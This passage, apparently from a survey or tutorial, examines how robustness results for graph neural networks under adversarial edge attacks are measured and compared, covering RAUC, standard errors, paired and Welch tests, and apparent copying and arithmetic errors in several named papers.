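$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{5}\left(\frac{83.5+47.5}{2}+76.6+70.4+65.1+59.6\right)=67.4\%$$

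Pro-GNN's AUC is 77.5%. Because the area includes the clean accuracy, losing clean accuracy lowers a defense's AUC. But the AUC averages over attack budgets, so two defenses whose accuracy curves cross can have similar scores. HANG and GCORN have AUCs of 74.3% and 74.2%, although one is better at small budgets and the other at large ones.

AUC also depends on where the curve stops. In Mujkanovic and colleagues' targeted attacks, nearly every target fails before the largest budget, so the AUC mostly measures how quickly the model fails. Under a global attack, accuracy keeps falling at budgets too large to be realistic, and there is no obvious budget at which to end the curve.

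Their solution is the relative AUC, or RAUC, which counts only the area above the MLP's accuracy. Once a GNN falls below that line, a user would do better to discard the graph, so further losses no longer matter. If $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the MLP's accuracy and $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve reaches it, then

$$\text{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

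They scale the result so that an MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy scores 100%.

With Metattack, the GCN is above the MLP by 21.4, 14.5, 8.3 and 3.0 points at the first four budgets. It is below the MLP at 20%, and the straight line between the last two points crosses 62.1% at a budget of about 17.7%. The areas of the four pieces are

$$89.8+57.0+28.3+4.1=179.1$$

A perfect model would stay 37.9 points above the MLP at every budget, so calculating the area between its curve and the MLP's line requires a largest budget. With a largest budget of 25%, the perfect area is 37.9 × 25 = 947.5, and the GCN's RAUC is 19%. Pro-GNN stays above the MLP over the whole range and scores 41%. With a largest budget of 15%, the same results give 31% for the GCN and 48% for Pro-GNN. RAUC values are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same largest budget and a similar MLP.

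RAUC is much more sensitive than AUC to a better attack because it subtracts the part of the accuracy that an attack on edges cannot affect. Replacing the GCN's Metattack curve with its envelope lowers AUC only from 67.4% to 66.0%, but it lowers RAUC by a fifth, from 19% to 15%.

### Clean accuracy and robustness

Training an image classifier to resist attacks often makes it less accurate on ordinary images. Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for this trade-off by plotting their models' clean accuracy against RAUC under the strongest global attacks on Cora. They found none, and the more accurate models tended to be more robust. They add that stronger future defenses might still show a trade-off.

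Part of this pattern comes from how RAUC is defined. It starts from the gap between a model's clean accuracy and the MLP's accuracy, so a model that is more accurate at every budget scores higher even if the attack lowers its accuracy by just as many points. For example, raising the GCN's whole Metattack curve by one point raises its RAUC by about a tenth. The finding is still evidence against the idea that these defenses gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that accurate models lose less accuracy when attacked.

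The study also left out adversarial training, the defense whose trade-off is best known from image research. In Gosch and colleagues' inductive tests, adversarial training lowered a self-trained GPRGNN's clean accuracy by 2.8 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 5.5 points. That looks like a trade-off, and probably a worthwhile one for anyone who expects an attack.

### What the ± covers

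A ± after an accuracy describes how much the result varied when the researcher repeated something, and its meaning depends on what that was:

- Starting weights. The researcher trains the same model several times on the same split and the same graph.
- Splits. Each run uses different training and test nodes.
- Attacks. Many attacks involve random choices, such as the surrogate's starting weights or PGD's final draw of edges, so each run of the attack produces a different altered graph.
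- Targets. In a targeted attack, a new sample of target nodes also changes the result.

If a researcher computes one altered graph and trains a model on it ten times, the standard deviation covers only differences in the starting weights. It may be small even if another run of the same attack would have done far more damage. Using only one split can matter just as much. On PubMed, Shchur and colleagues' standard deviation for a GCN rose from 0.5 to 2.9 points when they varied the split as well as the starting weights.

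The 15 values from Ngo and colleagues' five splits with three runs each are not 15 independent results, because three runs on an unusually hard split will all be low. If $\sigma_{\text{split}}$ is the standard deviation between splits and $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ the standard deviation between runs on one split, the variance of the average over $K$ splits with $R$ runs each is

$$\text{Var}(\bar a)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{split}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{KR}$$

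If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between splits and 2 points between runs on the same split, the average over five splits with three runs each has a standard error of 1.9 points. Treating the 15 values as independent would understate it as 1.2. The standard error would fall with more splits but barely change with more runs per split.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

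Three different quantities can follow a ± sign. For $n$ results $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with average $\bar a$, the standard deviation is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

It describes how far a single run typically falls from the average, and it doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows. The standard error describes the uncertainty of the average itself:

$$\text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

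A 95% confidence interval is $\bar a \pm t\cdot\text{SE}$. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution and is larger when there are fewer runs.

| Independent runs | Factor $t$ | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.58 $s$ | 2.48 $s$ |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.45 $s$ | 1.24 $s$ |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.32 $s$ | 0.72 $s$ |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.10 $s$ | 0.20 $s$ |

The interval extends nearly two and a half standard deviations to each side of the average with three runs, but only a fifth of a standard deviation with 100.

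Wang and colleagues report SG-GSR's accuracy on Cora at a 25% budget as 77.8 ± 1.3% over ten runs. They label the 1.3 a standard deviation in their results table, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points and a 95% interval from 76.9% to 78.7%. But in their conference checklist, a form at the end of the paper, they label the same kind of figure a standard error. If the checklist were right, the standard deviation would be 4.1 points and the interval about three times as wide. The table is more likely to be right, because the statistical appendix also distinguishes standard deviations from standard errors.

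Any of these quantities can mislead if the results vary widely. Ngo and colleagues' largely random baseline attack, L¹D-RND, made a GCN misclassify 24.9 ± 33.1% of its targets on Squirrel. The standard deviation is larger than the mean, so the attack must have done very little in some runs and caused many misclassifications in others. A plot of the 15 results would be far more informative than their average.

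### Sampling error on Texas and Cora

Even a model with no randomness at all would have an uncertain accuracy, because a finite test set contains only some of the nodes it might have to classify. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent nodes, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test set | Nodes | One node is worth | Standard deviation at 80% accuracy |
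|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 37 | 2.7 points | 6.6 points |
| Cora, Planetoid split | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Cora, 10/10/80 split | 1,988 | 0.05 points | 0.9 points |

If a model classifies 30 of the 37 Texas pages correctly, its measured accuracy is 81.1%, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 66% to 91%. The Wilson interval works better on small samples than adding and subtracting two standard deviations. A single split of Texas is enough to show that one model is much worse than another, but not to rank two models that are five points apart.

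Attacked accuracy is often closer to 50%, where the formula gives its largest standard deviation, which is 8.2 points on Texas. The real uncertainty may be larger, because predictions for linked nodes tend to be right or wrong together and so carry less information than independent ones.

### Why ten splits are not ten new datasets

Averaging over several splits reduces uncertainty, but by less than the usual formula implies. The MLP's 81.9% accuracy on Texas is an average over ten splits with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, for which the formula gives a standard error of $4.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 1.5$ points.

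The ten splits of Texas draw on the same 183 pages, so they can't be treated as if each contained new pages. With 37 pages in each test set, the average page is in about two of the ten. Two random test sets share about seven pages. The training sets overlap more, with about 41 of their 87 pages in common.

The size of the graph limits what more splits can achieve. Even if a researcher could test the MLP once on each of the 183 pages in Texas without training on any of them, an accuracy of 82% would have a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A hundred splits would reduce the ordinary standard error to 0.5, but that figure measures only how precisely the researcher knows the average over random splits of these 183 pages, not how well the model would do on another department's website.

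A standard correction for overlapping splits adds the ratio of test nodes to training nodes:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{corrected}}=s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For Texas, the corrected standard error is $4.8\sqrt{1/10+37/87}=3.5$ points, more than twice the uncorrected 1.5. The correction is approximate, but it is much more accurate than treating the splits as independent.

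On Cora with the 10/10/80 split, two random test sets share 80% of their papers. The ± across splits therefore comes mainly from the choice of the 248 labelled training papers and hardly at all from the choice of test papers.

### Comparing two models on the same runs

When two models share their splits and altered graphs, the best way to compare them is to subtract their scores run by run. A hard split or a destructive attack lowers both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that shared effect. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the models' standard deviations and $r$ is the correlation between their scores, the standard deviation of the difference is

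$$s_\Delta=\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\,r\,s_1 s_2}$$

The higher the correlation, the smaller this becomes.

Wang and colleagues used a paired comparison for RGDM, their defense that adds synthetic nodes. They trained SG-GSR with and without RGDM on ten attacked versions of Cora, using the same ten for both, at a budget of 25%. RGDM's average gain was 1.3 ± 0.3 points, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of the ten differences. The test statistic for a paired t-test is

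$$t=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta/\sqrt{n}}=\frac{1.3}{0.3/\sqrt{10}}=13.7$$

A value this large would almost never occur by chance. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.1 to 1.5 points.

The gain looks much less certain in the ordinary results table, where the confidence intervals for SG-GSR (77.8 ± 1.3%) and SG-GSR with RGDM (79.1 ± 1.6%) overlap. But overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equally good, especially when the models share their runs.

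The formula also implies that $s_\Delta$ can't be smaller than the difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$, since a correlation can't be higher than 1. For Cora this minimum is 1.6 − 1.3 = 0.3. The reported value is also 0.3, which would require an almost perfect correlation. For Polblogs, a graph of political blogs, the minimum is 1.8 − 1.1 = 0.7, but the reported paired standard deviation is again 0.3, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same runs.

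Wang and colleagues say that the paired evaluation was separate and that its runs may not be the ones in the main table. However, at the 25% budget, all twelve paired gains match the differences between the tabulated averages to one decimal place, which would be surprising if the runs were separate. The method is sound and the gain may well be real, but the ± 0.3 is hard to trust without the ten individual scores for each model.

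Because an adaptive attack is designed for a specific defense, each model faces a different altered graph, and the researcher can pair the models' results only by data split.

Two models can also be compared node by node on the same test set. Suppose model A classifies 82% of 1,000 papers correctly and model B 81%, a difference of ten papers. If only one model is right on 50 of the papers, A is right on 30 of those and B on 20. With no real difference between the models, each would have an even chance of being the one that is right on each of those 50 papers. The difference between their counts would then have a standard deviation of about seven, so a lead of ten is weak evidence. If only one model were right on just 12 papers, and A were right on 11 of them, the same one-point lead would be convincing for that test set.

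### Welch's test and many comparisons

Readers who want to compare results from two papers rarely have the individual runs, so they can't pair them. Welch's t-test needs only the averages, the standard deviations and the numbers of runs:

$$t=\frac{\bar a_1-\bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}$$

For SG-GSR with and without RGDM, Welch's test on the tabulated figures gives $t=1.3/0.65=2.0$, just below the 5% significance threshold of about 2.1, although the difference is overwhelmingly significant under the paired test. SG-GSR's 2.1-point lead over HANG on PubMed is significant under Welch's test, with $t$ about 4.7.

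Ritzert uses Welch's test at the 5% level to compare results across the leaderboard of published graph learning papers. If a paper doesn't state its number of runs, Ritzert assumes four. This is cautious when the real number is higher. With standard deviations of one point, two averages must differ by 1.7 points to count as different with four runs each, but only by 0.9 with ten. The rule for missing standard deviations is less cautious. If neither paper reports one, any difference, even a tenth of a point, counts as significant.

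Ritzert doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists. Over 20 such independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. This matters most when a paper tests many combinations of dataset, attack and budget and highlights the few that came out well. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

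Wang and colleagues list 216 p-values for RGDM's gains under three attacks. All are below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about 11 that low. The lack of a correction for multiple comparisons is therefore not the main weakness, although none of the p-values would pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0002. The p-values are also hard to reconcile with the paired results. A $t$ of 13.7 corresponds to a p-value below one in a million, but the list gives 0.008 for the same comparison, which Wang and colleagues describe as an upper limit.

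### What a bold entry shows

In most results tables, bold type marks the best average in a row or column, but that lead may not be statistically significant or large enough to matter. In Ngo and colleagues' evasion tests on Cora with one changed edge, PR-BCD is in bold for the GCN because it caused 32.1% of targets to be misclassified, compared with 29.6% for Nettack. The standard deviations are about 4 and 5 points. Even if all 15 runs count as independent, Welch's test gives $t=1.5$, which is not enough to say that PR-BCD is the stronger attack. A paired test on the same splits might show whether it is.

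The model that scores best out of many tends to have benefited from luck, as does the best of many settings when a researcher chooses by test accuracy. If several models are about equally good, repeating the experiment could easily change which one is in bold in the table.

Counting the bold entries in a results table can make weak evidence look strong. Ngo and colleagues report that Nettack was the best attack in 36 of 48 cases on the citation graphs with two to five changes. Those cases come from only 12 combinations of model and dataset, each tested at four budgets. An attack that does best with three changes will usually do best with four as well, so the 48 cases are equivalent to far fewer independent comparisons.

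### Errors that a reader can find

Ngo and colleagues' paper contains two mistakes that are easy to miss and easy to correct. The first is in a table of results for the citation graphs, which gives the misclassification rate on Cora, with Nettack and one changed edge, as 29.60 ± 0.04 for the GCN and 6.80 ± 4.77 for GNNGuard. Taken literally, these figures mean that the GCN's result hardly varied, while GNNGuard's varied more than a hundred times as much.

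The ± for the GCN is almost certainly a fraction, so 0.04 means 4 percentage points. Each run has 50 targets, so its misclassification rate must be a multiple of 2%. The average of 29.60% is not, so the 15 runs can't all have had the same rate. If even one run differed from the rest by a single node, the standard deviation would be at least 0.5 points, well above 0.04. The other GCN rows in the table have the same problem. A reader who took the ± values as percentage points would conclude that nearly every difference between attacks on the GCN was significant.

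The second mistake is in the text, where Ngo and colleagues write that Nettack's average misclassification rate rose from 27.76% under evasion to 32.48% under poisoning and call this a relative increase of 4.72%. The rate rose by 4.72 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 17% (4.72/27.76). Their appendix correctly calculates the relative increases for separate datasets, about 22% for Cora and 33% for CiteSeer, so a reader comparing the two passages would think the overall effect was much smaller than the effect on either graph.

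In Wang and colleagues' detailed Metattack table, the ± values for a GCN with RGDM are identical to those for RGCN, a different model, in all 24 rows. The ± values for Pro-GNN with RGDM likewise match those for another model, GraphBel, in every row. Separate experiments would not agree to two decimal places in every row, so someone probably copied the values from the wrong columns.

The table for the PGD attack has another odd pattern. At a budget of 5%, the GCN's accuracy is exactly 8.00 points below its clean accuracy on Cora, Polblogs and PubMed, and 4.00 points below it on CiteSeer. Four drops calculated from averages over ten runs would almost never all be whole numbers. The affected entries need an explanation, or the results of the individual runs, before anyone relies on them, though neither pattern shows that RGDM doesn't work.

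## Comparing robustness results from different papers

Results tables often mix new experiments with figures from older papers. In the table of Metattack results for RGDM that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, an undefended GCN averages 83.5% on clean Cora, 65.1% when the attacker changes 15% of the edges and 47.5% at 25%. The same three averages appear in the table Jin and colleagues published with Pro-GNN in 2020.

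### A GCN row from 2020

| Budget | GCN on Cora, 2020 table | GCN on Cora, 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.50 ± 0.44 | 83.50 ± 0.44 |
| 5% | 76.55 ± 0.79 | 76.55 ± 0.79 |
| 10% | 70.39 ± 1.28 | 70.39 ± 1.28 |
| 15% | 65.10 ± 0.71 | 65.10 ± 0.71 |
| 20% | 59.56 ± 2.72 | 59.56 ± 1.72 |
| 25% | 47.53 ± 1.96 | 47.53 ± 1.91 |

All six averages match to two decimal places, and so do the other 18 GCN averages, on CiteSeer, PubMed and the blog graph Polblogs. With ten runs and a standard deviation of one point, two independent averages would typically differ by a few tenths of a point even under identical conditions. The 2026 row is therefore the 2020 result, not a new test of the GCN. The rows for GAT, RGCN and SVD-GCN also match.

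The standard deviations match less well. The 2020 table has 15 standard deviations of 2 or more, and in 2026 the first digit of each is replaced with a 1. The largest is for SVD-GCN on Polblogs at 25%, where ± 9.93 became ± 1.93. That narrows the 95% confidence interval from about 14 points wide to under 3. The cause is unclear, but the 2020 table is the better source for the spread of these older results.

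Some results also appear under a different method's name. The 2026 table lists the 2020 averages for GCN-Jaccard on the three citation graphs under UAG, a later defense. Jin and colleagues also tested a variant of Pro-GNN that ignores node features when it cleans the graph. The 2026 table lists that variant's Cora results under GraphBel and its CiteSeer results under HANG, so the HANG row for CiteSeer is not evidence of how well HANG performs there.

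### What the Pro-GNN results showed

Pro-GNN treats the attacked graph as a noisy version of a clean one. It learns a new adjacency matrix $S$ together with the weights of a GCN by minimising

$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat{L}X)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GNN}}$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the attacked matrix $A$. The second favors a graph with few edges, and the third favors one with a simple overall pattern (a low rank). The fourth penalizes edges between nodes with different features, using a matrix $\hat{L}$ computed from $S$. The last is the GCN's ordinary training loss. The Greek letters weight the terms.

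The table gives the 2020 accuracies under Metattack at a budget of 25%.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47.5% | 56.9% | 75.5% |
| RGCN | 50.5% | 55.4% | 68.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 52.1% | 57.2% | 82.7% |
| GAT | 54.8% | 61.9% | 65.4% |
| Pro-GNN, ignoring features | 56.5% | 66.4% | 86.7% |
| GCN-Jaccard | 60.8% | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| GCN with no edges | 62.1% | 63.8% | 84.1% |
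| Pro-GNN | 69.7% | 69.0% | 86.8% |

On Cora, full Pro-GNN was the only model that did better than a model that ignores the citations. Jin and colleagues put the latter's result in a separate table, and the 2026 comparison leaves it out. A reader of the later table sees SVD-GCN beat the GCN by 4.5 points, but cannot tell that both are well below the model without citations.

The omission also affects how good RGDM looks. At 25%, RGDM raises the GCN's accuracy on Cora from 47.5% to 61.4%, the largest gain in the table, but a GCN without any edges scored 62.1%. RGDM with a GCN also scores below the edge-free GCN on CiteSeer (62.8%) and PubMed (81.5%). With the stronger SG-GSR model, RGDM scores far above the edge-free GCN on all three datasets.

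### What copying and sharing make comparable

Copying a row from an earlier paper's results table saves computing time and avoids the risk that a careless rerun makes the old method look worse than it is. But the comparison is only fair if the new model is tested on the same test nodes and the same altered graphs. Two runs of Metattack can do different amounts of damage. If the attack on the new model was milder than the one in 2020, some of the apparent gain would come from the attack. Running the plain GCN on the new altered graphs and printing the result beside the old one would show whether this happened.

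A copied row also reflects the tuning decisions of the original paper. Jin and colleagues used the default settings for GCN and GAT, but tuned the number of hidden units for RGCN, the similarity threshold for GCN-Jaccard and the rank for SVD-GCN. A defense published in 2026 may therefore be compared with an untuned GCN from 2020.

Jin and colleagues ran their baselines with the DeepRobust library, and Ngo and colleagues later reused code from it. When two papers use the same implementation of Nettack, their results at least come from the same algorithm. But they also share its defaults and any bugs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separately written programs. Even with shared code, Ngo and colleagues had to leave GCN-Jaccard out of their tests on the Wikipedia graphs because of an implementation error.

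Ready-made attacked graphs, such as the "unit test" collection of Mujkanovic and colleagues, let researchers compare results from different papers split by split, because everyone who uses them with the right split has the same false edges, training labels and test nodes. However, results on these graphs don't show how well a new defense would withstand an attack designed for it.

### Why CiteSeer has two clean accuracies

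In Wang and colleagues' paper, the GCN's clean accuracy on CiteSeer is 72.0% in the Metattack table and 81.0% in the Nettack table. As on Cora, the two figures differ because the first covers the whole test set and the second covers only Nettack's targets, which are test nodes with a degree above 10.

That rule comes from Jin and colleagues. They attacked every such node on Cora, CiteSeer and Polblogs, but only a random 10% of them on PubMed, to save time. Wang and colleagues say they followed the earlier paper in sampling 10%, but they do not say that this applied only to PubMed.

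Readers can infer the number of target papers from the reported accuracies. If each of ten runs tests the same number of targets, $n$, the average accuracy must be a multiple of $1/(10n)$. The GCN's five attacked accuracies on CiteSeer (78.41, 74.92, 63.97, 55.40 and 47.62%) all fit $n=63$. For example, 47.62% is 300 correct predictions out of 630. Its five attacked accuracies on Cora fit $n=83$.

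These can't be 10% samples, because CiteSeer would then need 630 test papers with at least 11 links each. Those papers would use 6,930 of the graph's 7,336 edge ends, leaving only 406 for the other 1,480 papers, which need at least one each. So the attacked figures almost certainly cover all the well-connected test papers, as in the 2020 design. The fixed count also suggests that all ten runs used the same split, because the number of well-connected test papers would normally vary between splits. The two clean figures don't fit counts of 63 and 83 papers, so they may come from a different experiment.

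The 63 papers are under 4% of CiteSeer's 1,688 test papers. A GCN probably classifies them more accurately because it has more citations to average. But the same selection rule lowers clean accuracy on Cora from 83.5% to 81.4%, so there is no standard correction for converting between accuracy on the selected papers and accuracy on the full test set. With only 63 papers, the sampling error is also about 5 points, compared with a reported ± of 1.4.

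Mixing up the two clean accuracies gives the wrong drop. With five changes per target, the GCN's accuracy on CiteSeer falls from 81.0% to 47.6%, a loss of 33 points. A reader who used the clean accuracy from the Metattack table would incorrectly calculate a loss of 24 points.

### Rerunning the attacks under one protocol

It is even harder to compare attacks across papers, because each paper introducing an attack chose its own test. Ngo and colleagues went back to the original evaluations:

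| Attack | Splits | Target nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Five splits or sets of starting weights | 40, half by margin and half at random |
| FGA | Unclear | Random, chosen by label |
| SGA | Unclear | Random |
| PR-BCD | Three | Similar to Nettack's |
| GOttack | One | Same as Nettack's |

GOttack is similar to Nettack but faster, and it considers only edges to nodes with certain structural roles. Gaps in the original tests made it impossible to rank these attacks from the published numbers. The Nettack paper gave no standard deviations, the code for evaluating FGA was never released, and the paper that introduced PR-BCD did not compare it with Nettack or FGA because it focused on large graphs.

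Ngo and colleagues therefore reran everything, testing seven attacks (six published and one naive attack of their own) on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel and ogbn-arxiv. They attacked nine defenses (eight according to the abstract) and four undefended GNNs. The undefended models were GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN (which adds up neighbours' representations instead of averaging them) and PNA (which combines several ways of aggregating them).

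The experiments used five random splits (only one on ogbn-arxiv), with three runs per split and 50 target nodes per run, and tested both evasion and poisoning attacks. Both the attackers' surrogate models and the models under attack were tuned.

They report 453,461 experiments, 354,501 for tuning and 98,960 for attacks. Both totals seem to contain addition errors. The dataset totals in the tuning table add up to 340,350, which is 14,151 less than the published total. A column listing the number of configurations also totals 14,151, so someone probably added that column by mistake. The numbers in the attack table add up to 92,210, and the published total seems to count 9,000 feature attacks where the table lists 2,250. The real number of experiments is therefore between 432,000 and 440,000, still far larger than any single paper's test of a new attack.

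### How much tuning and target choice matter

To measure the effect of tuning, Ngo and colleagues repeated the tests on undefended models with fixed settings. The average absolute change in misclassification rate was 5.2 points, and individual changes ranged from −16.4 to +19.1. One of the largest effects was for SGA poisoning attacks on GIN, where the rate differed by an average of 15.27 points over the five budgets.

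Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and CiteSeer, perhaps because tuning for clean accuracy favors models that rely more on the edges. On PubMed, tuned models were sometimes harder to attack, especially GraphSAGE. So a reader can't know in advance whether an untuned baseline makes an attack look stronger or weaker. The version without tuning also left the surrogates untuned, so these differences may not come only from tuning the attacked models.

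Target choice had a larger effect. Including nodes chosen for their degree lowered misclassification rates by an average of 9.8 points (6.9 on Cora, 7.5 on CiteSeer and 15.0 on PubMed). The largest difference was about 26 points, when PR-BCD attacked a GCN on PubMed with three changes. The rates differ because the mix of nodes differs. If an attack succeeds on 10% of well-connected targets and 60% of the others, the misclassification rate is 60% for a sample with no well-connected nodes and 50% for a sample where one node in five is well connected.

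Ngo and colleagues conclude that tests which ignore degree overstate how effective attacks are. This is a fair warning for graphs where most nodes have many neighbours, but it is less convincing for Cora, where only about 4% of test nodes have a degree above 10. The ten best-connected nodes make up 20% of their sample, so their attack success rates on Cora may well understate the risk to a typical node.

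### Rankings and the naive attack

The best attack depended on the model under attack. PR-BCD, which used a GCN as its surrogate, beat Nettack against the GCN in 10 of the 15 evasion settings on the citation graphs. Against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA, it did not beat even FGA. A paper that tests attacks only on a GCN therefore favors attacks that use a GCN as their surrogate.

The ranking of the attacks also depended on the defense. FGA had the best average rank against ElasticGNN, a defense that limits how much a few false edges can change a node's representation, but was second to last against GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its main patterns. The type of graph mattered with or without defenses. Against defended models, Nettack's average rank was 2.08 on the citation graphs and 6.10 on the Wikipedia graphs, the worst of the seven attacks there.

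The naive attack, L¹D-RND, needs no surrogate or gradients. For each change, it randomly decides whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add an edge, it randomly samples nodes that are not the target's neighbours and connects the target to the one with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the neighbour with the highest score, which is based on the size of that neighbour's features and those of its own neighbours. Attacking 50 nodes in Cora with one change each takes about 0.2 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for Nettack and 159 seconds for PR-BCD.

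The naive attack did the most damage in 19 of 45 defended evasion settings on the citation graphs, and in 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt how much the more complex attacks have achieved. But each set of 45 covers only three defenses, tested on three datasets at five attack budgets. Against GRAND alone, the naive attack did the most damage in 26 of 30 settings across evasion and poisoning. If GRAND is one of the three defenses, the naive attack came first in only 11 of the 60 settings for the other two. That is 18%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven attacks came first equally often. Against GCN-Jaccard, the naive attack always came last, and Nettack had the best overall average rank against the defenses on these graphs. These results are therefore weak evidence that optimised attacks in general are no better than the naive one.

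### Limits of the benchmark

The benchmark covers only targeted attacks on static graphs, so it provides no evidence about Metattack. It also leaves out certificates and nearly all adaptive attacks.

Ngo and colleagues tuned extensively, but much more for some models than others. On each split, they tried 4,374 configurations for GRAND and 2,187 for the GCN, but 48 for GNNGuard, 27 for GCORN and only 6 for GCN-Jaccard. Trying more configurations doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, because they were selected by clean accuracy, but GCN-Jaccard still had far fewer chances to do well than the GCN. They did not tune how the starting weights are set, which they acknowledge can also affect robustness.

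Some of the papers' written conclusions need checking against their tables. Ngo and colleagues write that, on the citation graphs, poisoning is generally easier to defend against than evasion. But in their averages over the seven attacks with one changed edge, all nine defenses misclassified more targets under poisoning than under evasion on both Cora and CiteSeer.

### The earlier Graph Robustness Benchmark

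Zheng, Zou and colleagues released the Graph Robustness Benchmark in 2021. According to Ngo and colleagues, it mainly covers global evasion attacks, leaves out targeted attacks and poisoning, and doesn't distinguish between homophilous and heterophilous graphs. Its results therefore can't be compared with most others in the field. A global evasion test doesn't train the defense on a poisoned graph, and the average accuracy it measures doesn't show what happens to a single node, such as one person's account, when an attacker uses the whole attack budget on it.

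The two benchmarks barely overlap, since the newer one has only targeted attacks. Neither covers Metattack, even though the 2020 results that reappeared in 2026 are for Metattack. Readers still depend on individual papers for those results.

### Baselines that are weaker than published results

A baseline can be weak because its result was copied from an older results table or because the method was rerun badly. Ritzert compared the results extracted for the graph learning leaderboard and found that in 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a result that another paper had already published for the same method on the same dataset.

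"At least one" makes the problem sound somewhat worse than it is. If a paper lists ten baseline results and each has a 10% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 65%. The share of individual results that were too low was smaller, and was highest on Actor, at 29.6%. It was lower on the Open Graph Benchmark, where a public leaderboard makes it easy to look up the best known result.

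Ritzert also measured how much the weak results matter, by asking how far the better published value would move a method toward the best result on the dataset:

$$\frac{|\text{value in this paper}-\text{best published value for the method}|}{|\text{value in this paper}-\text{best result of any method}|}$$

Suppose a paper reports 70% for a baseline that reached 75% elsewhere, and the best method of all scores 80%. The baseline's shortfall is 5 points and the apparent gap is 10, so the ratio is 5/10 and half of the gap comes from the baseline's low reported result. The ratio was at least a half in 38.5% of cases.

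Some of these gaps must come from incompatible protocols, lucky results or the leaderboard's loose rule for results without a standard deviation. The 67.1% is therefore better read as the share of papers with a baseline worth checking, rather than an unfair one.

The leaderboard excludes results under attack, so this work doesn't show how often attacked baselines are too weak. The finding does apply to the clean column of a robustness table. Attacked accuracies are probably no more consistent, since they depend on the attack as well as the same splits and tuning. They are also harder to check, because a low clean accuracy for a GCN suggests a badly trained model, but a low attacked accuracy could equally mean that the attack was strong.

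### Deciding whether two figures are comparable

The checks below start with those that most often rule out a comparison or change its meaning. The example is a GCN on Cora under Nettack, with one change per target. Wang and colleagues report 75.06% accuracy, and Ngo and colleagues report that the model misclassified 33.47% of targets when retrained on the altered graph.

1. Find out who ran each experiment. Ngo and colleagues ran theirs for the benchmark. The 75.06% fits 83 targets over ten runs, which matches the 2020 design of Jin and colleagues, so its settings are probably the ones in the Pro-GNN paper.
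2. Convert both figures to the same measure. A misclassification rate of 33.47% means 66.53% accuracy, which seems to put the two results 8.5 points apart. But every target in the benchmark was correctly classified before the attack, so accuracy there started at 100%. In the other paper it started at 81.43%. The attack therefore cost 33.5% of the correct predictions in one study and about 8% in the other (6.37/81.43), a fourfold difference.
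3. Compare the graphs and splits. Both studies used 10% of the nodes for training and 80% for testing. The 75.06% comes from the largest connected component and apparently from one split. The benchmark used five splits, and its dataset table leaves it unclear whether it used the component or the whole graph.
4. Compare the nodes behind each figure. This is where the pair fails. One study attacked all 83 test papers with a degree above 10. The other attacked 50 nodes per run, including the ten with the fewest links and the ten that the model was least sure about.
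5. Compare the attacks. Both studies used Nettack before training, with one change per target. They may have used different surrogates, since the benchmark tuned its own and the 2020 study kept the default settings.
6. Compare how the authors trained the model under attack. The 2020 GCN had default settings, while the benchmark chose the best of 2,187 configurations on each split.
7. Compare the difference with the uncertainty, if the figures have passed the other checks. This pair has not, so a significance test would only confirm that two different experiments gave different results.

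The two figures are compatible, but they don't show that either group's GCN was more robust. In the benchmark's poisoning tests on the citation graphs, the average misclassification rates for high-degree targets ranged from 5% to 28%, which includes the other study's 8%. A direct comparison would require either the benchmark's rate for high-degree Cora targets alone when Nettack makes one change, or a run of the benchmark's tuned GCN on the 83 papers.
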